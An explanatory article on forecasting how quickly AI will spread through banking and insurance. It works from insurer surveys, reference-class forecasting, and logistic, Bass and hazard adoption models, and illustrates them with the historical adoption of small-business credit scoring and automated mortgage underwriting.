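# Forecasting how fast AI spreads through regulated industries from past adoption records

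## What is being forecast, and why start from past records

Forecasting from adoption records means predicting how fast a new technology will spread by measuring how fast comparable technologies did. For artificial intelligence (AI) in banking and insurance, the comparable technologies are analytics tools those industries adopted earlier, such as credit scores, fraud-detection software and statistical pricing models. A forecaster works out how many years each tool needed to reach most firms, how long firms spent on trials and what regulators delayed or barred, then estimates how far AI will depart from that pattern. Adoption means a firm's first real use of a technology, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as real use.

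One example of a quantity to forecast is the share of American car insurers that will have AI deciding claims by 2030. The best starting figure comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set common standards. In autumn 2021, state regulators questioned the larger car insurers about AI and machine learning (software that derives its rules from data), and 193 companies answered. *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) reported a headline result of 88% for companies that used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, but the detailed answers on claims look very different.

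| What counts as use | Car insurers (of 193) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using, planning or exploring AI anywhere in the business | 169 | 88% |
| Using AI somewhere in claims | 135 | 70% |
| Giving human claims adjusters information | 96 | 50% |
| Setting settlement amounts | 50 | 26% |
| Approving claims | 9 | 5% |
| Denying claims | 0 | 0% |

A forecaster who counts any use of AI in claims starts from 70% and has little growth left to predict, while one who counts only approvals starts from 5%, with nearly all of the spread still to come. They could forecast 95% and 20% for 2030 and both be right.

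The adoption figure also depends on how AI is defined. Regulators deliberately counted generalized linear models when they surveyed health insurers, according to NAIC's *Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). These are regression formulas that insurers used long before anyone called them AI, and the regulators had left them out of the car and home surveys. Even specialists mix up definitions of adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) gives 84% as the share of 93 health insurers using, planning or exploring AI. NAIC's *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025) puts that share at 92%, and NAIC reported 84% for current use alone.

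A forecasting question must therefore specify the act, the firms and the date. For example, at the end of 2030, what share of US car insurers with more than $75 million in annual premiums will let an AI model approve or deny claims in their ordinary business? This question still counts very large and mid-sized insurers equally, so the answer could differ a good deal from the share of claims that AI decides.

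### The stages of use

A tool can pass through six stages between first reaching the market and affecting an industry's output, so a forecaster has to specify which stage the forecast is about.

A tool is available once a firm could buy or build it, but availability alone does not lead to adoption. In the 2023 survey of life insurers that Cole and colleagues summarise, 67 companies were not using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. Of these, 48 saw no compelling business reason to use it, and 26 thought the risk did not fit their strategy or risk appetite.

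The next stage is the pilot, a limited trial that the firm's ordinary business does not yet depend on. Production use begins when the system works on real customers, money or records. Home insurers surveyed in 2023 were at both stages with subrogation, in which an insurer recovers the cost of a claim from whoever caused the damage. Almost 10% had got as far as a prototype model for this task, and nearly 23% already used a model for it.

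A firm can have AI in production in one department but not in others, so use across the firm is a further step. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* reports that the insurance rating agency AM Best found live AI most often in IT and software development (38%) and in administration and operations (27%). Claims, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and actuarial departments were at varying levels of exploration. Insurance Journal (2026) attributed the obstacles to one underlying issue, whether an insurer's data and systems are mature enough to support AI safely at scale.

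Insurers also use AI in decisions that regulators supervise. Some life insurers use models to approve or decline applicants and assign them to risk classes, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide updated in April 2026. An applicant can complain about such a decision, and a regulator can demand the reasons for it. The car insurers' answers show the effect of this scrutiny, with ten times as many companies using AI to inform adjusters as to approve claims.

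The last stage is a measurable effect on output, such as more claims settled per employee or a lower cost per policy. In the AM Best survey, 68% of respondents named employee productivity as a goal of their AI spending, but Risk & Insurance called the return on that spending elusive.

Few tools go through these stages in order. A coding assistant can spread through an insurer's whole IT department and raise its output without being used in any supervised decision, while a pricing model can be used in supervised decisions but only within the actuarial department. So a record of one stage is weak evidence about another, and the forecaster has to collect dates for each stage separately.

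### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of similar past cases. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why a forecast should start from base rates. They distinguished case data, which describe the matter at hand, from base-rate data, which describe how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the case data are its author, style and plot, and the base-rate data are how many copies novels of that type sell. People rely heavily on case data, even when those data are scanty and unreliable, and neglect base-rate data.

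In planning, this neglect produces what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take. A planner thinks through the steps of a project, finds that each is likely to go well, and concludes that the whole project will too. Suppose an insurer's claims model needs eight steps, including data cleaning, a vendor contract, legal review and staff training, and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all eight finish on time is 43%. The remedy is to base the estimate on how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call this the outside view, and the step-by-step approach the inside view.

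*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a case from Kahneman's experience. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum and estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team pressed on and finished after eight years. The expert had known how similar teams had fared but had not thought to use that knowledge in the estimate.

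Kahneman and Tversky did not tell forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. They proposed a compromise, in five steps: choose the reference class (the set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate), find its average and spread, make an intuitive estimate, judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, and pull the estimate towards the class average accordingly. As a formula:

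corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and past outcomes, which is 1 if the predictions were perfect and 0 if they were worthless. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

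The same arithmetic works for adoption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier tools took an average of 12 years to reach half the firms in an industry, an analyst expects AI to take four, and ρ for such predictions is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 12 − 0.3 × 8, or 9.6 years. Much of the dispute over how fast AI will spread is about these inputs. Someone who thinks knowledge of AI's abilities predicts adoption very well will set ρ close to 1 and stay near four years, while someone who remembers overconfident forecasts about earlier technologies will set it low and forecast something closer to 12.

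A good predictor narrows the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, if a predictor has correlation ρ with the outcome, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%. People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did far better, apparently because they learn the outcome the next day, whereas anyone forecasting how a technology will spread through banking waits years to learn it.

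Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a working procedure, reference-class forecasting, and applied it to transport projects. On average, roads had cost 20.4% more than planners estimated, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and railways 44.7% more, and the estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. The procedure uses the whole distribution of past overruns, so a planner can choose how much risk to accept. For example, the promoters of Edinburgh's second tram line estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers used the record of earlier rail projects instead and found that an 80% chance of staying within budget required adding 57% to the base cost, for a total of £400 million.

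The British government has required such adjustments for large transport schemes since 2004, and Flyvbjerg's later *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) traces the official percentages to this work. A government review, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, has since extended the data beyond building costs to schedules, benefits and running costs. Of these, schedules are the closest to the timing of adoption. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the procedure with the usual project-forecasting techniques on real projects and found that it performed best for both cost and time. Themsen (2019) disputes the method's accuracy in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation: The inaccuracy of reference class forecasting*.

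The procedure is harder to apply to AI in finance because there are few past cases. Flyvbjerg had 172 completed road projects to draw on, but banking and insurance have only a handful of earlier analytics tools, some with patchy records, so a single odd case can shift the average. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky partly addressed the first problem by comparing a different quantity. Two development projects may have very different costs, yet their percentage overruns are comparable. Similarly, credit scoring and fraud detection do different jobs, but the number of years each took to go from its first user to half of all firms can go into one class. On unprecedented outcomes, Kahneman and Tversky also argued that a forecaster can keep a chance of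 predicting the rare exception only by wrongly predicting that many ordinary cases will be exceptional.

Flyvbjerg also cautions that some forecasts go wrong through honest optimism and others because the forecaster benefits from a favorable number, as cities do when they compete for railway funds. Base rates help honest forecasters but do little for someone who doesn't want an accurate answer. A company selling AI to banks has an interest in forecasts of rapid adoption.

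### What makes an industry regulated

For this kind of forecast, an industry is regulated if a public supervisor licenses its firms, can inspect their records, and can stop or change a particular product, price or decision. Having laws to obey is too loose a test, because nearly every firm does. A supermarket that schedules its staff with AI must follow employment law, but no official examines the scheduling model. An insurer that sets premiums with AI deals with state regulators, who have overseen its industry for more than 150 years. The regulators stress in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) that an insurer's duties are the same whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Sometimes the law reserves the decision for a person. Under a 2024 California act, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may determine whether a treatment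 is medically necessary. This limits how far health insurers in the state can automate refusals based on medical necessity, however good the models become.

Supervision also produces records, which is the practical reason for starting with banks and insurers. According to NAIC's *Data Call* (2021), the car insurers' survey was compulsory for companies that were licensed to sell car insurance in any of nine states and had at least $75 million in national premiums, and they had to answer for their business nationwide. This avoided the bias of voluntary surveys, which tend to attract firms with something to say about AI. In many states insurers must also file their prices with the regulator, often together with the method behind them, and under prior approval they may not use new prices until the regulator agrees. Filings are dated, so a researcher can see when each company first used a given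 pricing technique. American banks file quarterly financial statements, known as call reports, which for years have included a question on whether customers can carry out transactions on the bank's website. The answers provide a record of online banking adoption at each bank.

The records are incomplete. The NAIC has surveyed each line of insurance only once (cars in 2021, homes and life in 2023, health in 2025), so the surveys can't show a trend within any line. Cole and colleagues suggest adding an AI supplement to insurers' annual statements, which would show changes over time. Small companies fall below the survey thresholds. About 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers said they used outside data or models under contracts that limit what regulators can see. Insurers also seldom have to report abandoned pilots, so official records cover production use much better than the trials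 before it.

Better data on AI adoption may be coming. As of March 2026, twelve states were testing a standard set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about how much AI they use, where, and under what controls. The NAIC expected to adopt the questions at its autumn meeting. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) described AI governance as moving from insurers' written policies into regulators' examinations, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the trial was expanding.

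### The method in five steps

With a precise question and a set of records, the forecast proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a curve. The forecaster chooses an equation for how the share of firms using a tool rises over time, usually an S-shape. The choice comes early because it determines which facts to look for: a starting date, a speed, and a ceiling at which the spread stops.
2. Collect the records of earlier tools, stage by stage, with a note of who counted as a user. Failures and unfinished pilots belong in the set. Had the curriculum expert recalled only the teams that finished, the 40% that gave up would have vanished from the base rate.
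3. Adjust for the ways in which AI differs from its predecessors, including the rules it meets. Each adjustment needs evidence of its own, since this is where the inside view can creep back in.
4. Test the method on the past. The forecaster predicts the spread of an older tool using only what was known at the time, then compares the prediction with what happened.
5. Convert the share of firms into economic effect, by estimating how much of an adopting firm's work the tool touches and what it changes there. The nine car insurers that approved claims with AI in 2021 might have sent nearly all their claims through a model or only a few small ones, and a count of firms cannot distinguish the two.

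## Adoption curves and how they are fitted

An adoption curve usually starts out nearly flat, steepens as more firms take up the tool, and flattens again as it nears its ceiling. To fit one, a forecaster picks an equation with that shape and finds the constants that bring it closest to the recorded points. The usual choices are the logistic curve, the Bass model and the hazard model. Each is based on a different idea of why firms adopt, and the choice among them matters most when the record is short.

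One set of bank records can illustrate all of them. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) studied when large American banking organizations began using credit scoring on small-business loans. A credit score is a single number that estimates how well a borrower will repay. Lenders had scored consumers for some time but thought business loans too varied to score, until analysts found that the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment well, especially for loans under $100,000.

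In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked the 200 largest US banking organizations whether they used credit scoring for small-business loans and, if so, since which month. Ninety-nine replied. The researchers dropped four foreign-owned organizations for lack of information on their chief executives, which left 95, and counted adoptions up to June 1997. A bank counted as an adopter once it began scoring small-business loans, whatever share of its lending the scoring covered.

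| Year | New adopters | Total so far | Share of 95 banks | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1993 | 2 | 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 1994 | 6 | 9 | 9% | 7% |
| 1995 | 9 | 18 | 19% | 10% |
| 1996 | 28 | 46 | 48% | 36% |
| 1997, to June | 9 | 55 | 58% | 18% in six months |

The paper's abstract gives 56 adopters, but its table and text give 55, and the calculations below use 55. The last column is each period's new adopters divided by the number of banks that had not yet adopted when the period began. In 1996, for example, 28 of the remaining 77 banks adopted. The nine adoptions in 1997 cover only half a year. A rate of 18% in six months is equivalent to 33% in a year, so the pace had barely slowed.

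The 58% covers only the banks that answered the survey. The share of all 200 banks that scored small-business loans was about 28% if none of the banks that didn't answer did so, and 80% if all of them did. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but it can't be estimated more precisely from the survey alone.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-shaped equation is the logistic:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

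Here y(t) is the share of possible users that have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and e is about 2.718. The economist Zvi Griliches made the curve famous by applying it to hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that breeders produce by crossing selected parent lines. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) measured the share of each state's corn acreage that farmers planted with the new seed. Because he measured acres, his curves combine farms trying hybrids for the first time with farms extending them to more fields.

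To fit the curve, Griliches rearranged it into a straight line:

ln(y / (K − y)) = a + bt

where ln is the natural logarithm. Once K is known, ordinary regression gives a and b. Griliches chose K by eye, plotting the data on special graph paper and adjusting K until the points lay roughly straight. He left out observations below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling, where small errors in the data become large errors on the line.

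The logistic fit reduced each state's history to a starting date (the year it reached 10% of its ceiling), a speed (b) and a ceiling. Iowa started in about 1936, with a speed of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%. Georgia started in about 1948, with a speed of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%. On a logistic curve, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years, so it took Iowa about 4.3 years and Georgia 8.8.

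The curve's rate of growth at any moment is b × y × (K − y)/K. Growth is slow at first because few firms have adopted, and slow at the end because few remain to adopt. Griliches offered no strong argument for this equation and treated it as a summary of the data, a little more sophisticated than an average. Mansfield's *Technical change and the rate of imitation* (1961) studied how fast firms in four industries took up twelve innovations, and gave a reason for the shape. In his model, firms imitate one another, and a non-user becomes more likely to switch as more of its neighbors do. If the hazard rate among eventual adopters is b × y/K, the logistic follows exactly.

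Mansfield's data fitted the model well, but a good fit does not establish that imitation was the cause. Griliches and Sutch, for example, explained the same S-shaped curve for hybrid corn differently. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed differences in adoption speed mainly to profit, since farmers switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per acre and where farms grew more corn. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, reassessed the role of profitability with later data and improved estimating techniques. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, rejected the profit explanation for the early years, arguing that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. On Sutch's account, the first farmers responded to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary had founded the leading hybrid seed company,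 and later ones responded to the droughts of 1934 and 1936. The dispute matters when forecasting one tool's adoption speed from another's, because a new tool may be just as profitable but have no government department campaigning for it.

As a small test on the bank records, suppose a forecaster at the end of 1995 had the four year-end shares from 1992 to 1995 and assumed a ceiling of 100%. Counting 1992 as year 0, the regression gives a = −4.48 and b = 1.04, almost the same speed as in Iowa's cornfields. The curve then predicts 42% for the end of 1996 and 68% for the end of 1997. The recorded shares were 48% and 58%.

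On matching dates, the forecast was slightly too slow both times. It looks too high for the second year only if the dates are not matched, because the recorded 58% dates from June 1997, when the curve stands at 55%. The forecast did respectably for a curve fitted to 18 adopters, but it depended heavily on the assumed ceiling.

### The Bass model

A logistic curve cannot start from zero. If adoption comes only from imitation and nobody has adopted, nobody ever will. In 1969 Frank Bass proposed a model that removes this difficulty by adding a second reason to adopt. In the notation of the logistic, with counts of firms in place of shares:

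h(t) = p + q × N(t)/M

Here h(t) is the hazard rate, N(t) is the number of firms that have adopted by time t, and M is the ceiling expressed as the number of firms that will eventually adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that a firm adopts regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much the chance of adopting rises as other firms adopt. For the banks, p might reflect a sales visit from a vendor of scoring models, and q might reflect seeing a rival use one.

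With p at zero the model becomes the logistic. With q at zero the hazard rate stays constant, and adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. For yearly data, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, give the version that most forecasters fit:

new adopters in year t = [p + q × N(t−1)/M] × [M − N(t−1)]

The first bracket is the hazard rate at the start of the year, and the second is the number of firms still to adopt. With M set at 95 and the bank data for 1992 to 1995, least squares gives p = 0.016 and q = 0.99. A bank had less than a 2% chance a year of adopting independently, and nearly all the growth came from the imitation term. The fitted model predicts 16 new adopters in 1996 and a total share of 36%, but 28 banks adopted that year.

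The logistic predicted 42% from the same four years, even though the two equations are almost identical when p is this small. The forecasts differ because the yearly Bass formula holds the hazard rate at its January level until December, while the logistic updates it continuously, so a bank that adopts in March can influence one that decides in October. With adoption more than doubling in a year, this difference in timing changes the forecast by six percentage points.

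Lilien and colleagues list the model's other assumptions, several of which fit banking poorly. The model assumes that the ceiling is fixed, that every potential adopter can come into contact with every other, and that imitation always speeds adoption. A bank that watches a competitor lose money on a badly built scoring model may well delay adopting its own. The model also assumes that adoption of one tool doesn't depend on adoption of others, but a bank with paper loan records would need to computerize them before it could use a scoring model.

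### The hazard model and censoring

Both the logistic and the Bass model treat firms as interchangeable. A hazard model lets the chance of adopting differ from firm to firm, so it can address the question of which banks move first. It starts from two quantities. S(t) is the probability that a firm has still not adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which adoptions occur at time t, as a proportion of all firms. The hazard rate is then:

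h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The forecaster has to choose a mathematical form for S(t). Akhavein and colleagues chose the Weibull distribution, because the banks were adopting at an increasing rate and the Weibull allows the hazard rate to climb:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^γ)

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x, λ (lambda) is a scale parameter that sets how soon firms adopt, and γ (gamma) is a shape parameter. The hazard rate is constant when γ is 1 and rises over time when γ is above 1. The researchers estimated λ at 0.194 and γ at 2.67, so the hazard rate roughly triples each time the elapsed time doubles.

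The median time to adoption is the t at which S(t) equals one half. This requires (λt)^γ = ln 2, so t = (ln 2)^(1/γ) / λ = 0.872 / 0.194, or 4.5 years. By the same steps, the chance of having adopted reaches 10% at 2.2 years and 90% at 7.0 years, a gap of about 4.8 years. These figures are for a bank with average characteristics. Large banks adopted earlier and small ones later, so the spread across the whole group would be somewhat wider.

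The recorded share passed one half early in 1997, which puts t = 0 around the middle of 1992. The 90% point then falls in 1999, two years after the data end. A good part of the 4.8 years is therefore extrapolation, and it depends on the Weibull's ceiling of 100%. S(t) falls to zero as t grows, so every bank eventually adopts in this model.

The great advantage of the method is its treatment of censoring. By June 1997, 40 of the 95 banks had not adopted. They have no adoption date, but they do carry information, since each had held out for the whole period. The model uses both groups when it looks for the constants that make the data most likely:

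log-likelihood = Σ [ d × ln f(t) + (1 − d) × ln S(t) ]

The sum runs over all the banks. For a bank that adopted, d is 1, and the bank contributes the likelihood of adopting when it did. For a bank that had not, d is 0, and the bank contributes the probability of going that long without adopting. If an analyst dropped the 40 banks that had not adopted, the median adoption date would move from about February 1997 to about May 1996, and the remaining data would show every bank adopting within five and a half years.

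Akhavein and colleagues let λ vary with eleven characteristics of each bank and its market. Bigger banks adopted sooner. The estimated coefficient on log assets is −0.197, which means that a bank with twice the assets of another waited about 13% less time, and one with ten times the assets about 36% less. With ten times the assets, the median wait falls from 4.5 years to 2.9. The usual explanation is that a scoring system costs about as much to set up for a few loans as for many, so a big lender recovers the cost faster. The evidence is moderate in strength, with a 6% probability of a coefficient this large arising by chance if size made no difference.

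Banks in the New York Federal Reserve district also adopted about 31% earlier, but the sample included only seven of them. The share of a bank's assets in small-business loans had no detectable effect on when it adopted, although banks with a larger share stood to gain most from the tool. Profitability had no detectable effect either.

The chief executives' traits made no detectable difference either. The researchers had expected executives with postgraduate degrees to be more willing to adopt, and thought long tenure could either speed or delay adoption. The coefficient on degrees was almost exactly zero. The coefficient on tenure implies that ten more years in the job shortened the wait before adoption by under 3%, with a margin of error from about 18% shorter to 16% longer. With only 55 adoptions, the study could not rule out a modest effect. Banks whose chief executives held advanced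 degrees had used scoring for longer on average, but large banks were also more likely to have such executives, and the researchers suspected that size explained the link.

The measure of size linked to earlier adoption changed between drafts. In the published version, *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2005), the hazard model links earlier adoption to having more branches, and the abstract no longer mentions assets. Assets and number of branches have a correlation of 0.80 in the 2001 data, and a sample of 95 banks is too small to separate their effects reliably. The study supports the conclusion that large banks adopted first, but forecasters should be careful about attributing their lead to any one measure of size.

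### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The logistic forecast for the banks did well partly because it used a ceiling of 100%. A forecaster in 1995 could reasonably have assumed a lower one, because small-business loans made up only 1.7% of the average bank's assets and many bankers believed that such lending depended on knowing the borrower. The table below compares the original fit to the 1992–1995 data with a fit to the same data that uses a ceiling of 60%.

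| Date | Recorded | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| End of 1993 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| End of 1994 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| End of 1995 | 18.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| End of 1996 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 36.0% |
| June 1997 | 57.9% | 55.3% | 43.3% |
| End of 2000 | no data | 97.9% | 59.5% |

The curves never differ by more than about half a bank over the four years used for fitting, but by the end of 2000 they are 38 percentage points apart. The curve with the 60% ceiling fits the early record more closely, so a forecaster who chose the ceiling by fit would have ended up with the less accurate forecast.

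While y is small compared with the ceiling K, the logistic is almost the same as y = K × e^(a + bt), which is exponential growth. K and e^a appear only as a product, so a lower ceiling with a higher a gives practically the same curve. The curves begin to differ noticeably only when growth slows.

Estimating the ceiling, M, by regression makes matters worse. Fitting the Bass model's M, p and q together to the 1992–1995 data puts the ceiling at 17 banks, one fewer than had already adopted. When 1996 is included, the best fit has no ceiling because yearly adoptions were still accelerating.

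Other researchers found the same problem in better data. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien examined twelve innovations and noted that estimated ceilings often lie close to the last recorded number of adopters. As the record grew, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in q. The bias remained when they simulated data in which the Bass model was exactly true. Under realistic conditions, the method could put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. They attributed the bias to how little information a few smooth data points contain, and found that estimates from more flexible models changed even more as data were added.

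Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, also found that the Bass model was unstable with limited data and predicted the peak year of first purchases too early. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, estimates are stable only if the data include both the takeoff and the slowdown, which are the events a forecaster most wants to predict. A curve fitted to the first few years of a technology's adoption will tend to rise too fast and level off too soon.

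One solution is to set the ceiling from other evidence and estimate only the speed from the adoption data. Lilien and colleagues recommend this and suggest using surveys of long-term purchase intentions. Such surveys tend to overstate later purchases, and ceilings can also change. In 1957 Griliches put the ceiling for hybrid corn at 60% of acreage in Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later he described the South as heading for 70 to 80%, and said that ceilings would change with better hybrids and better markets for corn. A fixed ceiling is a strong assumption for a tool that improves every few months.

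A forecaster can also use data from other products. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, estimated how the Bass constants vary across dissimilar products and used that variation as the starting point for a new product's forecast. This applies the outside view, with earlier products as the reference class. But Lilien and colleagues point out that the available curves come almost entirely from successful products, so forecasts based on them are too favorable.

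The most recent attempt to predict adoption without a product's own history is *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, August 2026). They surveyed American adults in 2022 about 65 consumer technologies, asking which ones their households owned, how useful, enjoyable and easy to use people would find them, and whether others encouraged their use. They asked about ownership again in 2025. For each technology, they fitted a model to the other 64 and predicted the share of people who owned it. Predictions from the product's age alone missed by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding the human ratings cut the error to 12.0 points, and using ratings from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 instead cut it to 7.5 and 7.1 points respectively.

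Some of the AI models' advantage may come from hindsight, since they gave their ratings in 2026, when it was already clear which products had caught on. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but their check could not cover the 65 technologies themselves.

The ratings did not help predict how ownership changed over time. Assuming no change in ownership between 2022 and 2025 gave an average error of 3.2 points. Using each product's 2022 ownership and its age reduced the error to 2.6 points, and adding the ratings did not reduce it further. Vartanova and colleagues consider this test too weak to be conclusive, because ownership of most of the products changed little in three years. For now, ratings of this kind may help a forecaster judge how widely people will own a product, but not when ownership will reach that level.

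## How earlier scoring and automation tools spread through banking

Adoption dates have to come from the records of earlier tools. A useful record gives the year a tool entered commercial use, the share of possible users that had it on at least two later dates, and who those possible users were. Few banking technologies have such a record. In 2001 Akhavein and colleagues found only three earlier quantitative studies of how a financial innovation had spread, all using the same data on cash machines. Economists had studied the spread of farm and factory technologies for longer and far more often.

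### Cash machines

Banks began installing cash machines at the end of the 1960s, and the shared data set covers the decade that followed. In two of the three studies, from 1984 and 1987, Timothy Hannan and John McDowell found that larger banks adopted sooner, as did banks in markets where a few competitors held most of the business. The second finding fits the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that firms with market power innovate more because they can raise money more easily and spread their risks. For small-business credit scoring, Akhavein and colleagues found that size mattered again, but they detected no effect of market concentration.

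Garth Saloner and Andrea Shepard used the same data in 1995 to look for a network effect. Customers get more out of a cash card when they can use it in more places, so a bank with many branches gains more from installing machines. Banks with many branches did adopt earlier. Extra locations don't make a scoring model more useful in this way, so cash machines are a doubtful member of a reference class for AI models. The three studies are also better at explaining the order in which banks adopted than at supplying a base rate. To get a base rate, a forecaster would need the yearly shares from the underlying data.

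### Consumer credit scores

Lenders first used statistical scores for car loans, credit cards and installment loans, according to *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004), a study for the US agency that then supervised the two largest mortgage buyers. Some lenders were scoring applicants by the 1970s, and the modern FICO score, designed by Fair, Isaac and Company, dates from 1989. The three national credit bureaus calculate it from their own files on each borrower, so a lender could adopt scoring by buying scores, without building a model.

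No standard data series tracks the share of consumer lenders that used credit scores each year. The starting date is also debatable, and measuring from the 1970s rather than 1989 would add more than a decade to the adoption time.

Scoring took years to spread from one kind of loan to the next. The first large bank to score small-business loans did so in 1992. In the same year Freddie Mac, one of the two big mortgage buyers, published a study showing that general credit scores predicted mortgage default. Many mortgage lenders still doubted it because a mortgage is secured by a house, and they expected default to depend mainly on the borrower's equity. By the time mortgage lenders widely adopted scoring, other departments of the same banks had been using it for years.

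### Automated mortgage underwriting

Among these tools, automated underwriting systems, which take the details of a mortgage application and recommend whether to lend, have the best record. Several firms built them early. The mortgage insurer PMI had worked on a statistical system since the 1980s. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began building its own system in 1991 after a refinancing boom left it short of underwriters, and rolled it out in 1993. Its developers derived the rules by observing expert underwriters' decisions.

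Freddie Mac had evidence that copying underwriters was a poor approach. In the mid-1990s its reviewers spent six months re-examining about 1,000 loans by hand, and the loans they approved performed no better than the ones they rejected. Applying a one-page statistical scorecard to 700 of the same loans took a few hours. Foreclosures were almost three times as common among loans that failed the scorecard as among those that passed.

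Lenders needed more than better predictions to adopt scoring. Mortgage insurers developed scoring early in the 1990s and offered to underwrite loans for small and mid-sized lenders, but Pafenberg reports that few took up the offer. Lenders took scoring seriously only after Freddie Mac released its Loan Prospector system in 1995 and its rival Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. Both companies are government-sponsored, and they buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities for investors. Their position in the market changed what lenders stood to gain from scoring.

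1. Lenders came to depend on selling their loans. A lender that sells a mortgage gets its money back and can lend again, and in the 1980s savings banks badly needed that cash. Loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not buy were worth less, so lenders followed the two companies' rules even for loans they meant to keep.
2. The buyers began scoring the loans themselves. From 1995, if a lender had not used the buyer's system, the buyer ran the loan through it at purchase. A lender that avoided the system did not avoid the scoring, which simply took place after the lender had committed its money.
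3. The buyers changed their requirements. Freddie Mac's guidelines of February 1995 told lenders to collect credit scores, according to Pafenberg. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, describe a strong recommendation to lenders that still underwrote by hand.
4. An approval became a certificate. For most loans without government backing, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and "caution" meant that a person had to underwrite the loan. The rest of the market also read "accept" as a sign of good quality, so some lenders ran every application through a system, including loans they had no plan to sell to either company.
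5. The system approved loans that the manual rules would have stopped. Those rules generally kept a borrower's debt payments below 36% of income, but Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers at up to 72% if they had strong credit, large down payments or savings. Freddie Mac kept the new rules secret, so a lender had to use the system to be sure of selling such a loan. Lenders without it risked losing the customer.

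Early versions of Desktop Underwriter offered much less on the fifth point because they mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual rules. Fannie Mae moved to statistical rules in about 1997. That may be one reason its system started more slowly, but two companies are too few to be sure. The figures below are the share of the loans each company bought that had gone through its own system. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected them, mostly from the companies' annual reports.

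| Year | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Interpolating between the yearly figures gives about 2.6 years for Fannie Mae's share to rise from 10% to 50%. Freddie Mac's share passed 10% between the 1995 launch and 1997, so the same rise took 2 to 4.5 years. Neither share reached 90%, because both leveled off near 60%. A logistic curve through Fannie Mae's 1997 and 2000 figures takes 3.0 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if the ceiling is 60%, and 3.5 years if it is 64%, the highest share in the annual reports.

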